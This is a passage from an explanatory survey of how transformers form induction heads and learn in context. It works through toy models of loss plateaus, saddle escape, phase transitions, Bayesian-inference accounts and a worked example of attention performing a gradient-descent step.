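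For real words, the benefit of context also shrank, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. This is weaker evidence of a lost ability, because the researchers measured the benefit as the classifier's accuracy on a middle layer minus its accuracy on the initial token vectors. That difference falls when the initial vectors come to contain the word's class, even if the model can use context as well as before. A harder test, with sentences like "The happy is dog", showed a change in what the model relies on, as the vectors increasingly encoded a word's usual class instead of the class its position implied.

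The researchers gave Pythia 1.4B a syllogism to complete, "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are …", and compared the probabilities of Z, the right answer, and Y. With familiar letters, accuracy became nearly perfect. With an unseen token for X, it rose early and then fell below chance. A model that scores below chance usually gives Y the higher probability. Literal copying would have the same effect, because Y followed "X are" the first time. The low score may therefore mean that copying outweighed reasoning, not that the model ignored its context.

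The published GPT-2 large scored 2% on unseen tokens and 93% on familiar ones. After 2,000 more training steps, in which about a tenth of the tokens had random vectors, it scored 93% on unseen tokens and 92% on familiar ones. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of the machinery for in-context learning and had lost only the ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

None of this shows that ordinary in-context learning fades in language models. In the 2022 models, the token-loss difference stayed at about 0.4 nats to the end of training. Natural text also has a large vocabulary with many rare words, which slowed the decline in the small experiments, and it is never fully predictable from memory, so the context stays useful. Singh and colleagues nevertheless warned in 2023 that the practice of training small models far longer than usual could make the decline possible, though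 they ran no experiments on large language models.

Changes in a model's induction heads are poor evidence of whether its in-context learning is fading. Few-shot accuracy was rising in the Pythia models as their induction heads turned into function vector heads, and in Xu's three models many heads stopped doing induction while others took over. In the two-layer network of 2025, the copying heads stayed in place but the ability disappeared because the heads that supplied them with information had changed.

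## Mathematical accounts of the sudden drop in loss

Singh and colleagues illustrated the plateau and sudden drop in their loss curves with a toy problem in which the product of three quantities must match a target. The simplest version of that problem has an exact solution, which shows how long the plateau lasts and what determines this.

### Three numbers that must multiply to one

In this version a, b and c are single numbers that stand for the previous-token head, matching and copying, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent in very small steps changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), so if all three start at the same value x, they stay equal, and

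dx/dt = x²(1 − x³)

The time needed to get from x₀ to x is the integral of 1/(x²(1 − x³)). This fraction equals 1/x² + x/(1 − x³), and integrating the two terms gives

t = 1/x₀ − 1/x + G(x) − G(x₀), where G(x) = x²/2 + x⁵/5 + x⁸/8 + …

From x₀ = 0.1, for example, reaching x = 0.5 takes 10 − 2 + 0.132 − 0.005, or about 8.1 units of time.

| x | Product x³ | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.499 |
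| 0.3 | 0.027 | 6.7 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.1 | 0.383 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 8.9 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 9.5 | 0.037 |

The loss falls by 5% in the first 6.7 units and by 92% in the next 2.8. Nothing external changes at 6.7 units. This differs from grokking, another case of late, sudden generalisation, because here the training loss itself stalls before dropping.

The term 1/x₀ accounts for most of the wait. Starting from 0.05 instead of 0.1 raises this term from 10 to 20, so x reaches 0.5 after about 18.1 units. The drop takes just as long as before, since x goes from 0.3 to 0.9 in 2.8 units in both cases.

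The wait also depends on how many parts are left to learn. If c is already 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x²), and a and b rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in 1.7 units. If b and c are both 1, a takes 0.6 units and the loss declines without a plateau. Singh and colleagues saw the same ordering of wait times when they supplied one or two working sub-circuits from the start.

The toy model can also fail to learn. If all three numbers start at −0.1, they rise towards zero more and more slowly and never cross it. A network that reliably escapes its plateau must therefore start on the correct side or be pushed there.

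*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a theorem that supports the toy's arithmetic for fully connected networks, which have no attention. The first r layers start with small weights of size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. The time to leave the starting region does not depend on ε if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. With three small layers, halving the starting weights doubles this time, as in the toy. The total depth changes only the constants. The proof covers smooth activation functions, squared loss and a single output, and it requires a target that correlates with the input at the start. It does not establish whether an induction circuit behaves like three such layers.

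### From one plateau to the next

For some models in the small experiments, the loss had several plateaus. In Edelman and colleagues' transformers, for example, it fell to the level achieved by predicting from single-token counts, stayed there, and then dropped to the level achieved with pair counts. Theorists call such a path "saddle-to-saddle" because training slows near one saddle point, escapes it, and then slows near another.

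A second toy problem shows how this can happen. It has two independent products, ab and cd, with the loss ½(3 − ab)² + ½(1 − cd)², and all four numbers start at 0.01. At first a and b grow like e^(3t), and c and d grow like e^t. The product ab reaches half its target at about 1.7 units of time, and cd does so at about 4.6. The loss starts at 5.0, falls to about 0.5, stays near that value (0.49 at 2.5 units and 0.46 at 3.0), and then falls to zero. At the plateau, the model has solved the larger part of the problem and almost none of the smaller part.

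On this view, a strategy based on counts of single tokens is a near-stationary point, where changing any one part of the network hardly lowers the loss. A strategy based on pairs of tokens is better, but the model can reach it only by changing several parts together. Rawal and DeWeese's survey of earlier work covers saddle-to-saddle paths in simple linear models and abrupt or near-stationary stages in in-context learning and linear attention. Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that uses the scores directly as weights, without softmax.

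The loss does not always fall in stages, however. Rawal and DeWeese also studied targets made up of several features, and their single-output networks left the starting point once, with all the features growing together in fixed proportions. A sequence of plateaus therefore requires something that separates the parts of the problem, such as the different growth rates in the example.

### Weights as a store of pairs

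The toy models treat each sub-circuit as one number. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied the matrices that a transformer has to learn. Its training sequences were generated from the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. The exceptions were a few "trigger" characters, each of which was always followed by the same output character within a sequence, with that output chosen anew for each sequence. A model therefore needed in-weights learning for the ordinary pairs and in-context learning for the triggers.

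An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the output characters after their first occurrence with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. This fits the theorems showing that a single layer needs to be very large for the induction task, although those theorems cover only what a network can represent and don't explain how training finds the two-layer solution. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those triggers. With varying triggers, it responded to every repeated character, so the model also had to determine when to use the head's output. It often used that output when the retrieved character was unlikely under the ordinary pair statistics.

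Bietti and colleagues analysed training by treating each weight matrix as an associative memory. If u is the vector for one token and v the vector for another, adding the outer product v uᵀ to a matrix stores the pair, and multiplying the matrix by u then returns v. One matrix can store many pairs if their vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, so the other stored pairs add only a little noise.

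Gradient descent produces such pairs on its own. When a single matrix predicts the next token from the current one, the gradient strengthens each pair in proportion to the next token's actual probability minus its predicted probability. Suppose, for example, that "b" follows "a" 30% of the time. An untrained model predicts a probability of 1/65, or 1.5%, so the pair's strength initially grows in proportion to a gap of 28.5 points, and it stops growing when the gap closes. This problem is convex, so it has no saddle points or poor local minima to delay training.

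That helps explain the order they observed. Storing the ordinary pairs takes only one matrix, while the induction mechanism needs three: the matrices that decide where the first and second layers attend, and the output matrix of the second layer. Bietti and colleagues froze the token and position vectors and several other matrices at random values, and trained only these three plus one linear layer that can store ordinary pairs. The model learned the ordinary pairs first, and the induction head developed more slowly.

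Within the induction mechanism, learning ran from the top of the network down. The output matrix learned first, while attention was still spread evenly over the context. An even average of earlier tokens contains the right answer mixed with everything else, so copying from the context helps a little even before attention is focused. Once copying worked, the attention matrices learned to focus. Bietti and colleagues also calculated that a few gradient steps, taken in this top-down order on the whole data distribution, approximately recover all the memories the mechanism needs. A later paper on the same problem described this demonstration as heuristic and noted that it requires a vocabulary much larger than the context length.

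### Finding which position depends on which

That later paper, *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* by Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), studies how the first layer learns to attend to the previous token when nothing in the training data marks that position as special. It generalises the Markov-chain task. A fixed graph gives each position at most one "parent" among the earlier positions. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, which determine how each token depends on its parent's token. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what follows it.

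If every position's parent is the position before it, the task is the one Edelman and colleagues used. If the parent of each even position is the odd position before it, the sequence alternates between items and labels. The first layer has to learn the graph, which never changes, and the second has to estimate the probabilities, which change with every sequence.

Nichani and colleagues proved that the gradient of the first layer's attention matrix measures the χ²-mutual information between tokens at different positions, which is a measure of how strongly they depend on each other. For two tokens x and y, it is the sum of p(x, y)²/(p(x)p(y)) over all possible values of x and y, minus 1, and it is zero when the tokens are independent.

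In one of the paper's example graphs, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, and position 2 is the parent of position 4. If there are two symbols and each token equals its parent's token 80% of the time, the parent-child pairs AA and BB each have probability 0.4, and AB and BA each have probability 0.1. The information between position 4 and its parent, position 2, is then 2 × 0.16/0.25 + 2 × 0.01/0.25 − 1 = 0.36. It is 0.13 between positions 4 and 1, which are two links apart, and 0.05 between positions 4 and 3, which are three links apart, so the largest value identifies the parent.

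The general reason is the data processing inequality, which states that information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies. When every position has a single parent, any information an earlier position shares with position 4 must have passed through position 2. The parent therefore gives the largest entry in the gradient, and the first layer converges to the graph. The argument fails when a position has two parents, since each carries information that the other lacks. For that case, the researchers constructed a solution that spreads the graph over several heads and found that trained transformers learned it, but they did not prove that training must produce it.

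Their experiments agree with the theorem. In a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 20 positions with 10 symbols, only three blocks of the weights became large. The first layer's block reproduced the graph. The second layer's matching block became close to an identity matrix, which favours identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues had found the same preference in language models by examining eigenvalues. The third block passed the retrieved token to the output. The same pattern appeared for other graphs.

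The proof covers more than the two-symbol, two-step calculation by Edelman and colleagues, because it follows training until the loss reaches its minimum. But it applies to a simplified transformer without MLPs, and to contexts much longer than the alphabet, which is the opposite of the vocabulary condition in *Birth of a Transformer*. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and contexts that may be shorter or longer than that, so neither condition clearly describes them.

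### Nineteen dimensions, of which three matter

Both proofs are for networks trained in prescribed stages. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, raised this as a limitation and analysed training in which all the weights can change at once. In their task, the model receives N pairs of items and labels and must predict the label of one of the items. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors of dimension D, and swapping the two halves of an item's position marker gives the marker of its label. The network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer.

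Such a network has 28D² weights, which is about 115,000 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that only 19 numbers change during training, whatever the size of D. The proof uses the fact that rotating all the items in the same way doesn't change the data distribution, so the average gradient can't depend on any particular direction in the space of items. The only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity, so the gradient for each block of the weight matrix reduces to a single number, or to two for the blocks that handle positions. If the weights start at zero, they keep this form throughout training. There are 3 such numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

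When the researchers trained this network, 3 of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest, and they correspond to the three parts of an induction circuit. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the query attend to the label that carries its item, and γ passes that label to the output. Training with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero gave almost the same loss curve, with the drop slightly earlier. This experiment shows that the three parts don't depend on the others to get started, which the theorem about 19 numbers does not imply.

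The researchers proved that when only these three numbers can change, γ always passes 1/2 first, then β, and finally α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². When N is large, doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore makes the whole process take about four times as long.

The order follows from how diluted the signal is at each step. Before training, both layers attend evenly to all positions. With 10 pairs and a query there are 21 positions, so the right label has a weight of about 0.048 in the average, and with 20 pairs the weight is about 0.024. That is enough to push γ up at a rate proportional to 1/N. The second layer could then learn to match, but the first layer gives it only an average in which the right item has a weight of about 1/(2N). The push on β therefore contains two such factors and is proportional to 1/N².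 Once γ and β are in place, α receives a strong push and finishes quickly, which completes the circuit and lowers the loss. This is the same top-down order as in *Birth of a Transformer*.

In the toy model that multiplies three numbers, training cannot begin if all three start at zero, and the length of the plateau depends on how small they are. Muşat and colleagues' network does train with all its weights starting at exactly zero, because untrained attention still passes on some of the correct label. Its plateau comes from the length of the context, not the size of the starting weights. Both effects could be present in real networks.

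Several assumptions limit the N² result. The vectors are exactly perpendicular, the query is always about the last pair, and the loss counts only the answer to the query. Querying the last pair makes the first layer's signal as weak as possible, because an untrained label head averages over everything before it, and the last label has the most before it. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, fixing where the previous-token head attends barely changed the loss curve, which fits the account that this part forms quickly once the others exist. But their sequences had only two pairs, too few to test the effect of N.

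Longer contexts seem to have the opposite effect in language models. According to the batch-and-context formula, a model with twice the context length needs about a third fewer updates to form induction heads. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer text gives it more practice per update, whereas Muşat and colleagues' network gets one question per sequence, whatever the length. Their N² result therefore applies to finding one relevant pair among many irrelevant ones, and it can't be used to predict when induction heads appear in language models.

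### What tips the network off the plateau

In the Markov-chain task, the loss plateaus at the level achievable with single-token counts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* calculates in detail how the model leaves this plateau. The researchers reduced a two-layer transformer to eight numbers plus a set of weights for relative position, and found that two quantities dominate the transition. One, δ, is the first layer's preference for the previous symbol, and the other, β, is how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol against what the first layer wrote.

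At the plateau, β and δ are both zero. In a rough calculation that replaces sums over particular sequences with averages, neither quantity lowers the loss without the other, so the loss changes only through the product βδ. This makes the plateau a saddle point. The product is positive when both quantities are positive and also when both are negative, but only the first combination leads to an induction head. The calculation does not explain why the models always found that combination.

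A more careful calculation shows that the plateau tilts slightly in the right direction, for two reasons.

- Averaged over random chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to be the one just before the current symbol. Attending to the previous symbol therefore helps a little by itself, and δ increases.
- A symbol that often follows the current one usually has the current one among the symbols before it. Even an even average over those symbols carries a trace of this, so matching helps a little before the first layer is selective, and β increases.

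Both effects shrink as sequences get longer, roughly as 1/N for δ and (log N)/N for β, so the two quantities grow slowly and steadily while the loss barely changes. When they reach about one, softmax turns modest differences in score into large differences in attention, and the loss drops sharply, which the researchers describe as a cliff.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random one, which removes the first effect but leaves the long-range statistics unchanged. Then only the coupling to β should drive δ, so δ should grow quadratically with time instead of linearly, while β should grow as before. Both predictions held in the reduced model. This is stronger support than a good fit to the original loss curve, because the theory predicted the changes in advance.

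The predicted waiting time grows as N/log N, so going from 256 to 1,024 symbols should lengthen the wait about 3.2 times, compared with 16 times if it grew as N². Both laws concern the formation of an induction head, but a longer Markov sequence has more occurrences of the current symbol, all of them useful, while a longer list of item–label pairs still has only one pair that answers the question. If the loss includes every position, as in a language model, the predicted time becomes about 2N/(log N)². The researchers confirmed the N/log N law in the reduced model and in a standard transformer without the MLP in its first layer. They also found that more elaborate ways of encoding position and more elaborate optimisers, which nearly all large language models use, introduce effects that the theory leaves out.

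### Progress that the loss does not show

If parts of the circuit improve during the plateau, the improvement should be measurable inside the network. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for this in small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and outputs the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. They used one layer of linear attention to rule out the small gradients that softmax can produce as the cause of a plateau.

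During the plateau, the model learned to copy the first number, which was an easy part of the task. It also began to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps some 80% of its outputs equalled the next output. Its internal vectors at different output positions became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the later parts of the network could hardly distinguish the positions.

Meanwhile the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually, well before the loss dropped. To test whether this mattered, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training, which shortened the plateau and reduced the collapse, with a peak similarity of about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both. When they supplied the finished attention matrices and retrained the rest, the plateau largely vanished. Supplying the finished MLP or the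 finished token vectors made little difference.

These tasks involve no induction, but learning where to attend is still the slow step, as it is in all the theories. The result also shows that the product structure alone can produce a sharp drop in a network without softmax, so the cliff in the Markov-chain theory can't be the only source of abruptness.

Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of the large language models Pythia and OLMo. This doesn't link these signs to the bump or to induction heads, which form at a particular later point.

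### True transitions and fast smooth changes

None of the calculations so far shows whether the change is a phase transition in the sense used in physics. In the product toy model, for example, the solution is a smooth function of time, and the drop looks sudden only because it is short compared with the time before it.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed one part of the induction circuit, the copying step in the first layer. Their network has a single attention head, which reads a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V and must output, at every position, the token before it. They asked which attention pattern is most probable after the network has seen P training sequences, rather than following the network through training. Before the network sees any data, its random weights make some patterns more likely than others. Training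 data raise the probability of patterns that predict well, and with enough data this effect outweighs the initial differences.

The symmetry of the task reduces the attention pattern to two numbers, known in physics as order parameters. One measures how much of the head's attention is spread evenly over the whole sequence, and the other measures how much goes to the previous token. Each pattern's score combines how well it fits the data with how improbable it is under random weights, and the pattern with the lowest score is the most probable. The result depends on the type of attention.

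With softmax, the score has two valleys, one near even attention and one near copying. As P grows the copying valley deepens, and at about 300 sequences it becomes the lower one. To see why this produces a jump, take an invented example in which even attention has a penalty of 0.2 per sequence, while copying has a penalty of 0.1 per sequence plus a fixed 30 for being an unlikely pattern. At 299 sequences even attention has the lower total by 0.1, and at 301 copying is lower by the same amount. Both totals change smoothly, but the best pattern switches completely. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and the freezing of water is the usual example.

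With linear attention, the network ignores the context until the amount of data reaches a threshold. Even attention to the whole sequence then rises continuously from zero, with a sharp onset, which makes this a second-order transition. The theory predicts the onset at about 23 sequences, although the description of the experiments gives about 100. From roughly 320 sequences, attention to the previous token gradually takes over. Lavie and colleagues call this change a crossover, meaning that it may be fast but has no sharp threshold. The even-attention stage corresponds to using single-token counts, as in the plateau in the Markov-chain task.

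They trained networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the results closely matched the theory. Every softmax run reached the best solution, but some linear attention runs got stuck in poorer ones, and the comparison excludes those runs.

An earlier analysis of a simplified linear transformer found that the parts of an induction head form at times proportional to L and L². Lavie and colleagues also object that such formulas can't distinguish a true transition from a crossover, because both can have a well-defined time. The objection applies equally to Muşat and colleagues' result, which has the same two rates. A proof that the circuit forms after a time proportional to N² gives the timing of the change but doesn't show whether it becomes infinitely sharp as the system grows.

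The first-order result, however, concerns the amount of training data, whereas a loss curve plots loss against training time. Lavie and colleagues argue that there is no warning before a softmax network starts to copy, so the onset cannot be predicted from any observable quantity. That holds when comparing finished networks trained on different amounts of data. Within a single training run, β and δ grow steadily throughout the plateau and so provide a warning, at least in small networks with softmax.

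Their conclusion that the type of attention determines the type of transition also seems too general. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied several softmax heads that must find one informative token among noise. The informative token can point in different directions, and a good solution assigns different heads to different directions. As the number of training sequences grows relative to the size of the token vectors, the heads begin to differ at a sharp threshold, but the change is continuous, so a softmax network can have a second-order transition. This is probably because of symmetry, since the heads are interchangeable at first, as are the two signs of a direction, and the heads can therefore start to differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Lavie and colleagues' linear network also has a symmetry, in which flipping the sign of both order parameters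 leaves the score unchanged, but softmax removes it.

Catteau and colleagues also connected the amount of data needed with the training time needed. In their model, both are set by C, the steepest downward curvature of the loss at the starting point. In the limit of strong regularisation and very small starting weights, both equal 1/C after suitable rescaling. A threshold in data can therefore appear as a sudden drop in loss during training when each step uses fresh data. The training time also grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the starting weights' size, as in the two-factor version of the toy model.

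Part of the derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics. The researchers checked the method's symmetry assumption against simulations but did not prove it for this case. They also trained small BERT models, which predict hidden words, on datasets of different sizes, and found that heads that track grammatical relations appeared over a narrow range of sizes. A finite experiment can't show a true transition, and no one has run the corresponding experiment for induction heads in a language model.

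### What the proofs assume away

The theories agree that the parts of the circuit depend on one another, but each proof needs a simplified setting.

| Account | Sequences | MLPs | Where the loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Character pairs from Shakespeare, with some pairs new in each sequence | One linear layer in place of MLPs | Every next token |
| Nichani and colleagues | Random tokens, each with one parent | None | Final prediction only |
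| Muşat and colleagues | Random vectors as items and labels | None | Final prediction only |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* | Random Markov chains | None in the reduced model | Final prediction, with an extension to every position |
| Lavie and colleagues | Independent random tokens | None | Every position, but the target is the previous token |

Leaving out MLPs removes the main place where a network could memorise answers. That is reasonable for explaining how an induction head forms on data where memorising is useless, but the proofs then can't describe the competition with memorisation that decided whether networks in the fading experiments learned to use their context at all. The circuit in the theory is also not quite the one that training produced in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where the full transformer's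 matching circuit ran mostly through the first layer's MLP, although an induction head doesn't need one.

Muşat and colleagues' reduction to 19 numbers depends on random data, in which no direction among the items is special. In real text, some words are far more common than others, related words have related vectors, and a repeated word is often followed by something new. Each of these gives the gradient preferred directions, so the weights need not stay in a 19-dimensional space. Averaging over all possible data at every step is another idealisation, since a real training step uses a noisy sample.

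When the loss counts only the final answer, a network has nothing else to learn, but a language model improves at many things during the phase change. The theories predict a drop in the part of the loss that depends on the circuit. Whether that drop is visible as a bump in the total loss depends on how much of the total that part makes up and how fast the rest is falling. None of the proofs model these two factors.

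Starting weights also affect when the drop happens. Muşat and colleagues treat zero as an approximation to the small random values that real networks start with. But starting from zero and training on the whole data distribution at every step makes every run identical, whereas Edelman and colleagues' ten models dropped at different times. In the product toy model, the wait is proportional to 1/x₀, so a modest difference in starting values becomes a large difference in timing, which could explain this variation. In language models, the timing of induction heads barely changed across three random seeds, possibly because a large model has so many heads that some pair always starts from a favourable position. No proof covers networks with enough heads to test this.

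## Theories that treat in-context learning as inference or regression

Theories of the loss plateau explain how training builds one particular circuit. Other theories describe what a trained model computes from its context, regardless of which heads are involved. Some treat this computation as inference about where the text came from, and others as fitting a small statistical model to the examples in the prompt.

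### Examples as evidence about a hidden concept

To predict text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for example, usually moves from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain few-shot learning. It calls the hidden choice that shapes a whole document its concept, θ. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is not a natural document, but its examples share a concept, and a model that identifies it will continue with "Polish".

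If the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, its prediction averages over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(answer | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt)

p(θ | prompt) = p(prompt | θ) p(θ) / Σ_θ′ p(prompt | θ′) p(θ′)

Here p(θ) is how common the concept is in the training text, and the second line is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model has learned two concepts. Under the nationality concept, the word after "was" is the person's nationality 60% of the time and their occupation 20% of the time. Under the occupation concept, these figures are swapped. Nine in ten training documents follow the occupation concept, so the odds of the nationality concept start at 1 to 9. Each example in the prompt that ends in a nationality triples those odds, because it is three times as likely under the nationality concept.

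| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | "Polish" | "physicist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

From the third example on, the model prefers "Polish". As with the Peru prompt, the examples only show which stored fact is wanted.

In general, n examples multiply the odds of a rival concept against the right one by e^(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the table, r is −ln 3, or about −1.1. If r is negative, the rival's odds shrink exponentially as n grows. But a prompt strings together independent examples, and a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is very unlikely in a biography. Such jumps can count as evidence for the wrong concept.

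Xie and colleagues prove that, with unlimited examples, the model's top prediction is still the best possible one if each example carries more information about the concept than the jump can distort. Longer examples help because they carry more information, while the distortion per example is fixed. If each token carried 0.3 nats of evidence and a jump could distort the result by 2 nats, five-token examples would carry too little evidence (1.5 nats), but ten-token examples would carry enough (3.0 nats). When the condition fails, the concepts that the examples can't rule out make similar predictions, and the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

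### What the Bayesian account assumes about text

The proof assumes that each document has one concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The prompt's concept must be among those in the training data. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not be much more likely under one concept than another. Under the prompt's concept, every state must be able to follow every other, so that no prompt is impossible. Real documents mix topics and purposes, so they satisfy these conditions loosely at best.

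Xie and colleagues tested the account on artificial text that satisfies its assumptions, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or the transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data, so the model was selecting among concepts it already knew rather than learning new ones.

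An LSTM, a recurrent network without attention heads, also learned from its context. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, it reached 96%, against 60% for a transformer with about as many parameters. Induction heads therefore aren't necessary for in-context learning on this dataset. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks had failed on handwritten characters, so whether a network needs attention seems to depend on the task.

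The theory does not explain two further results. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, but order makes no difference in the two-concept calculation. Larger transformers also did better even when their loss was no lower, whereas in the theory accuracy depends only on how well the model fits the training distribution. However, the difference in the example Xie and colleagues give, 81% for 12 layers and 85% for 16, is within the margins of error.

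Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound on the prediction error of log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components, or concepts, in the mixture that produced the text and τ is the length of the context. With 1,000 components and a context of 100, the bound is about 0.07. Doubling the context halves the bound. Squaring the number of components only doubles it, so the bound grows slowly with the number of concepts a model knows.

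### Transformers that match least squares

In regression, the hidden concept is a set of numbers. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x to predict y for the last x. Each x is a list of 20 random numbers. The researchers drew a new weight vector w for each prompt and set y = w · x. They use "in-context learning" in the few-shot sense.

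The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. Twenty examples determine 20 unknowns, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorising weight vectors can't easily explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million of them, and using the closest one would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 vectors did about as well, even though the closest of those would leave an error of about 0.5. The model also adapted to the kind of function it was trained on. When only three of the 20 weights were non-zero, the trained transformer did better than least squares, which doesn't make use of the zeros.

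Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the squared errors, can also be a form of Bayesian inference. If the weights w come from a standard normal distribution and the outputs contain noise of variance λ, it gives the Bayesian average over all possible w. Raventós and colleagues used this equivalence when they compared transformers with ridge regression as the number of training tasks grew.

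### One gradient step by hand

A network's correct answers don't show how it computes them. In 2022, two groups proved that transformers can run standard learning algorithms in a single pass over the prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives weights with which a transformer of fixed depth performs one gradient step on one example, using vectors whose size grows in proportion to d, the number of input dimensions. With vectors whose size grows in proportion to d², it can instead make one exact ridge-regression update.

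von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simpler construction that needs only one head of linear attention. Take two examples and the query x = (2, 1). The loss is (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², with N = 2, a learning rate of 0.4 and a starting point of w = (0, 0).

| Example | x | y | Dot product of x with the query | y times the dot product |
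|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The initial errors are −2 and −3, so the gradient is ½[−2(1, 0) − 3(1, 1)] = (−2.5, −1.5). One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 gives w = (1.0, 0.6), and the prediction for the query is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6.

The attention head gets the same number without computing w explicitly. Each position holds x and y, with 0 in place of the query's unknown y. The query and key matrices select only x, so the scores are the dot products 2 and 3. The value matrix produces −y, and the output matrix multiplies by the learning rate divided by N, which is 0.2. The head therefore adds −0.2 × (4 + 9) = −2.6 to the query's y slot, and reversing the sign gives 2.6.

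Each additional layer takes another gradient step. The head also acts on the examples' own positions, where it replaces the y values, 2 and 3, with the errors left after the first step, 1 and 1.4. If the query reads only from the examples, a second layer with the same weights adds 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 1.4) = 1.24 to the prediction. The result is 3.84, the same as after two gradient steps. Two layers are not enough to reach the exact fit, w = (2, 1), which predicts 5.

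### What training finds

Akyürek and colleagues stress that their proofs cover what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". To test what is learned, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. Its predictions were nearly identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After rescaling, its weight matrices matched those constructed to implement gradient descent, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. For one layer, this is strong evidence that training produces gradient descent.

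With more layers, trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To reproduce them, the researchers changed the algorithm so that each step also transforms the inputs, which speeds up learning when some input directions vary much more than others. For five separate layers, they had to tune a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer, and these ten fitted numbers make a close match less surprising. They also could no longer average the weights without increasing the loss.

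Standard transformer components also weakened the match with gradient descent. One softmax head couldn't equal a gradient step, but two came much closer because the difference between them cancels most of the distortion from softmax. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers in most transformers, made the network worse than gradient descent too.

Depending on the random seed, single-head networks either trained smoothly or made almost no progress for a long time before their loss suddenly dropped. With two heads, the loss fell quickly every time. These networks have only one attention layer, so they cannot form an induction circuit. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore not specific to induction heads.

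### Induction heads as a special case

von Oswald and colleagues describe the relation to induction heads in two ways that seem to conflict. Their abstract suggests that the induction head could be "a specific case of in-context learning by gradient descent learning within Transformers". Their introduction lists the copying mechanism of induction heads among existing mechanisms from which theirs "significantly differs".

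An induction head can also be performing a step of gradient descent. Suppose that each token has its own vector, that these vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and that each token in a text is an input whose output is the next token. The sequence A B C A B then supplies four examples, A→B, B→C, C→A and A→B. One gradient step from zero weights predicts (learning rate / 4) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x). For the final B, every dot product is 0 except the one with the earlier B, so the sum is C, the token an induction head would copy. When the vectors aren't perpendicular, examples that merely resemble the query also contribute, and the result is regression instead of copying.

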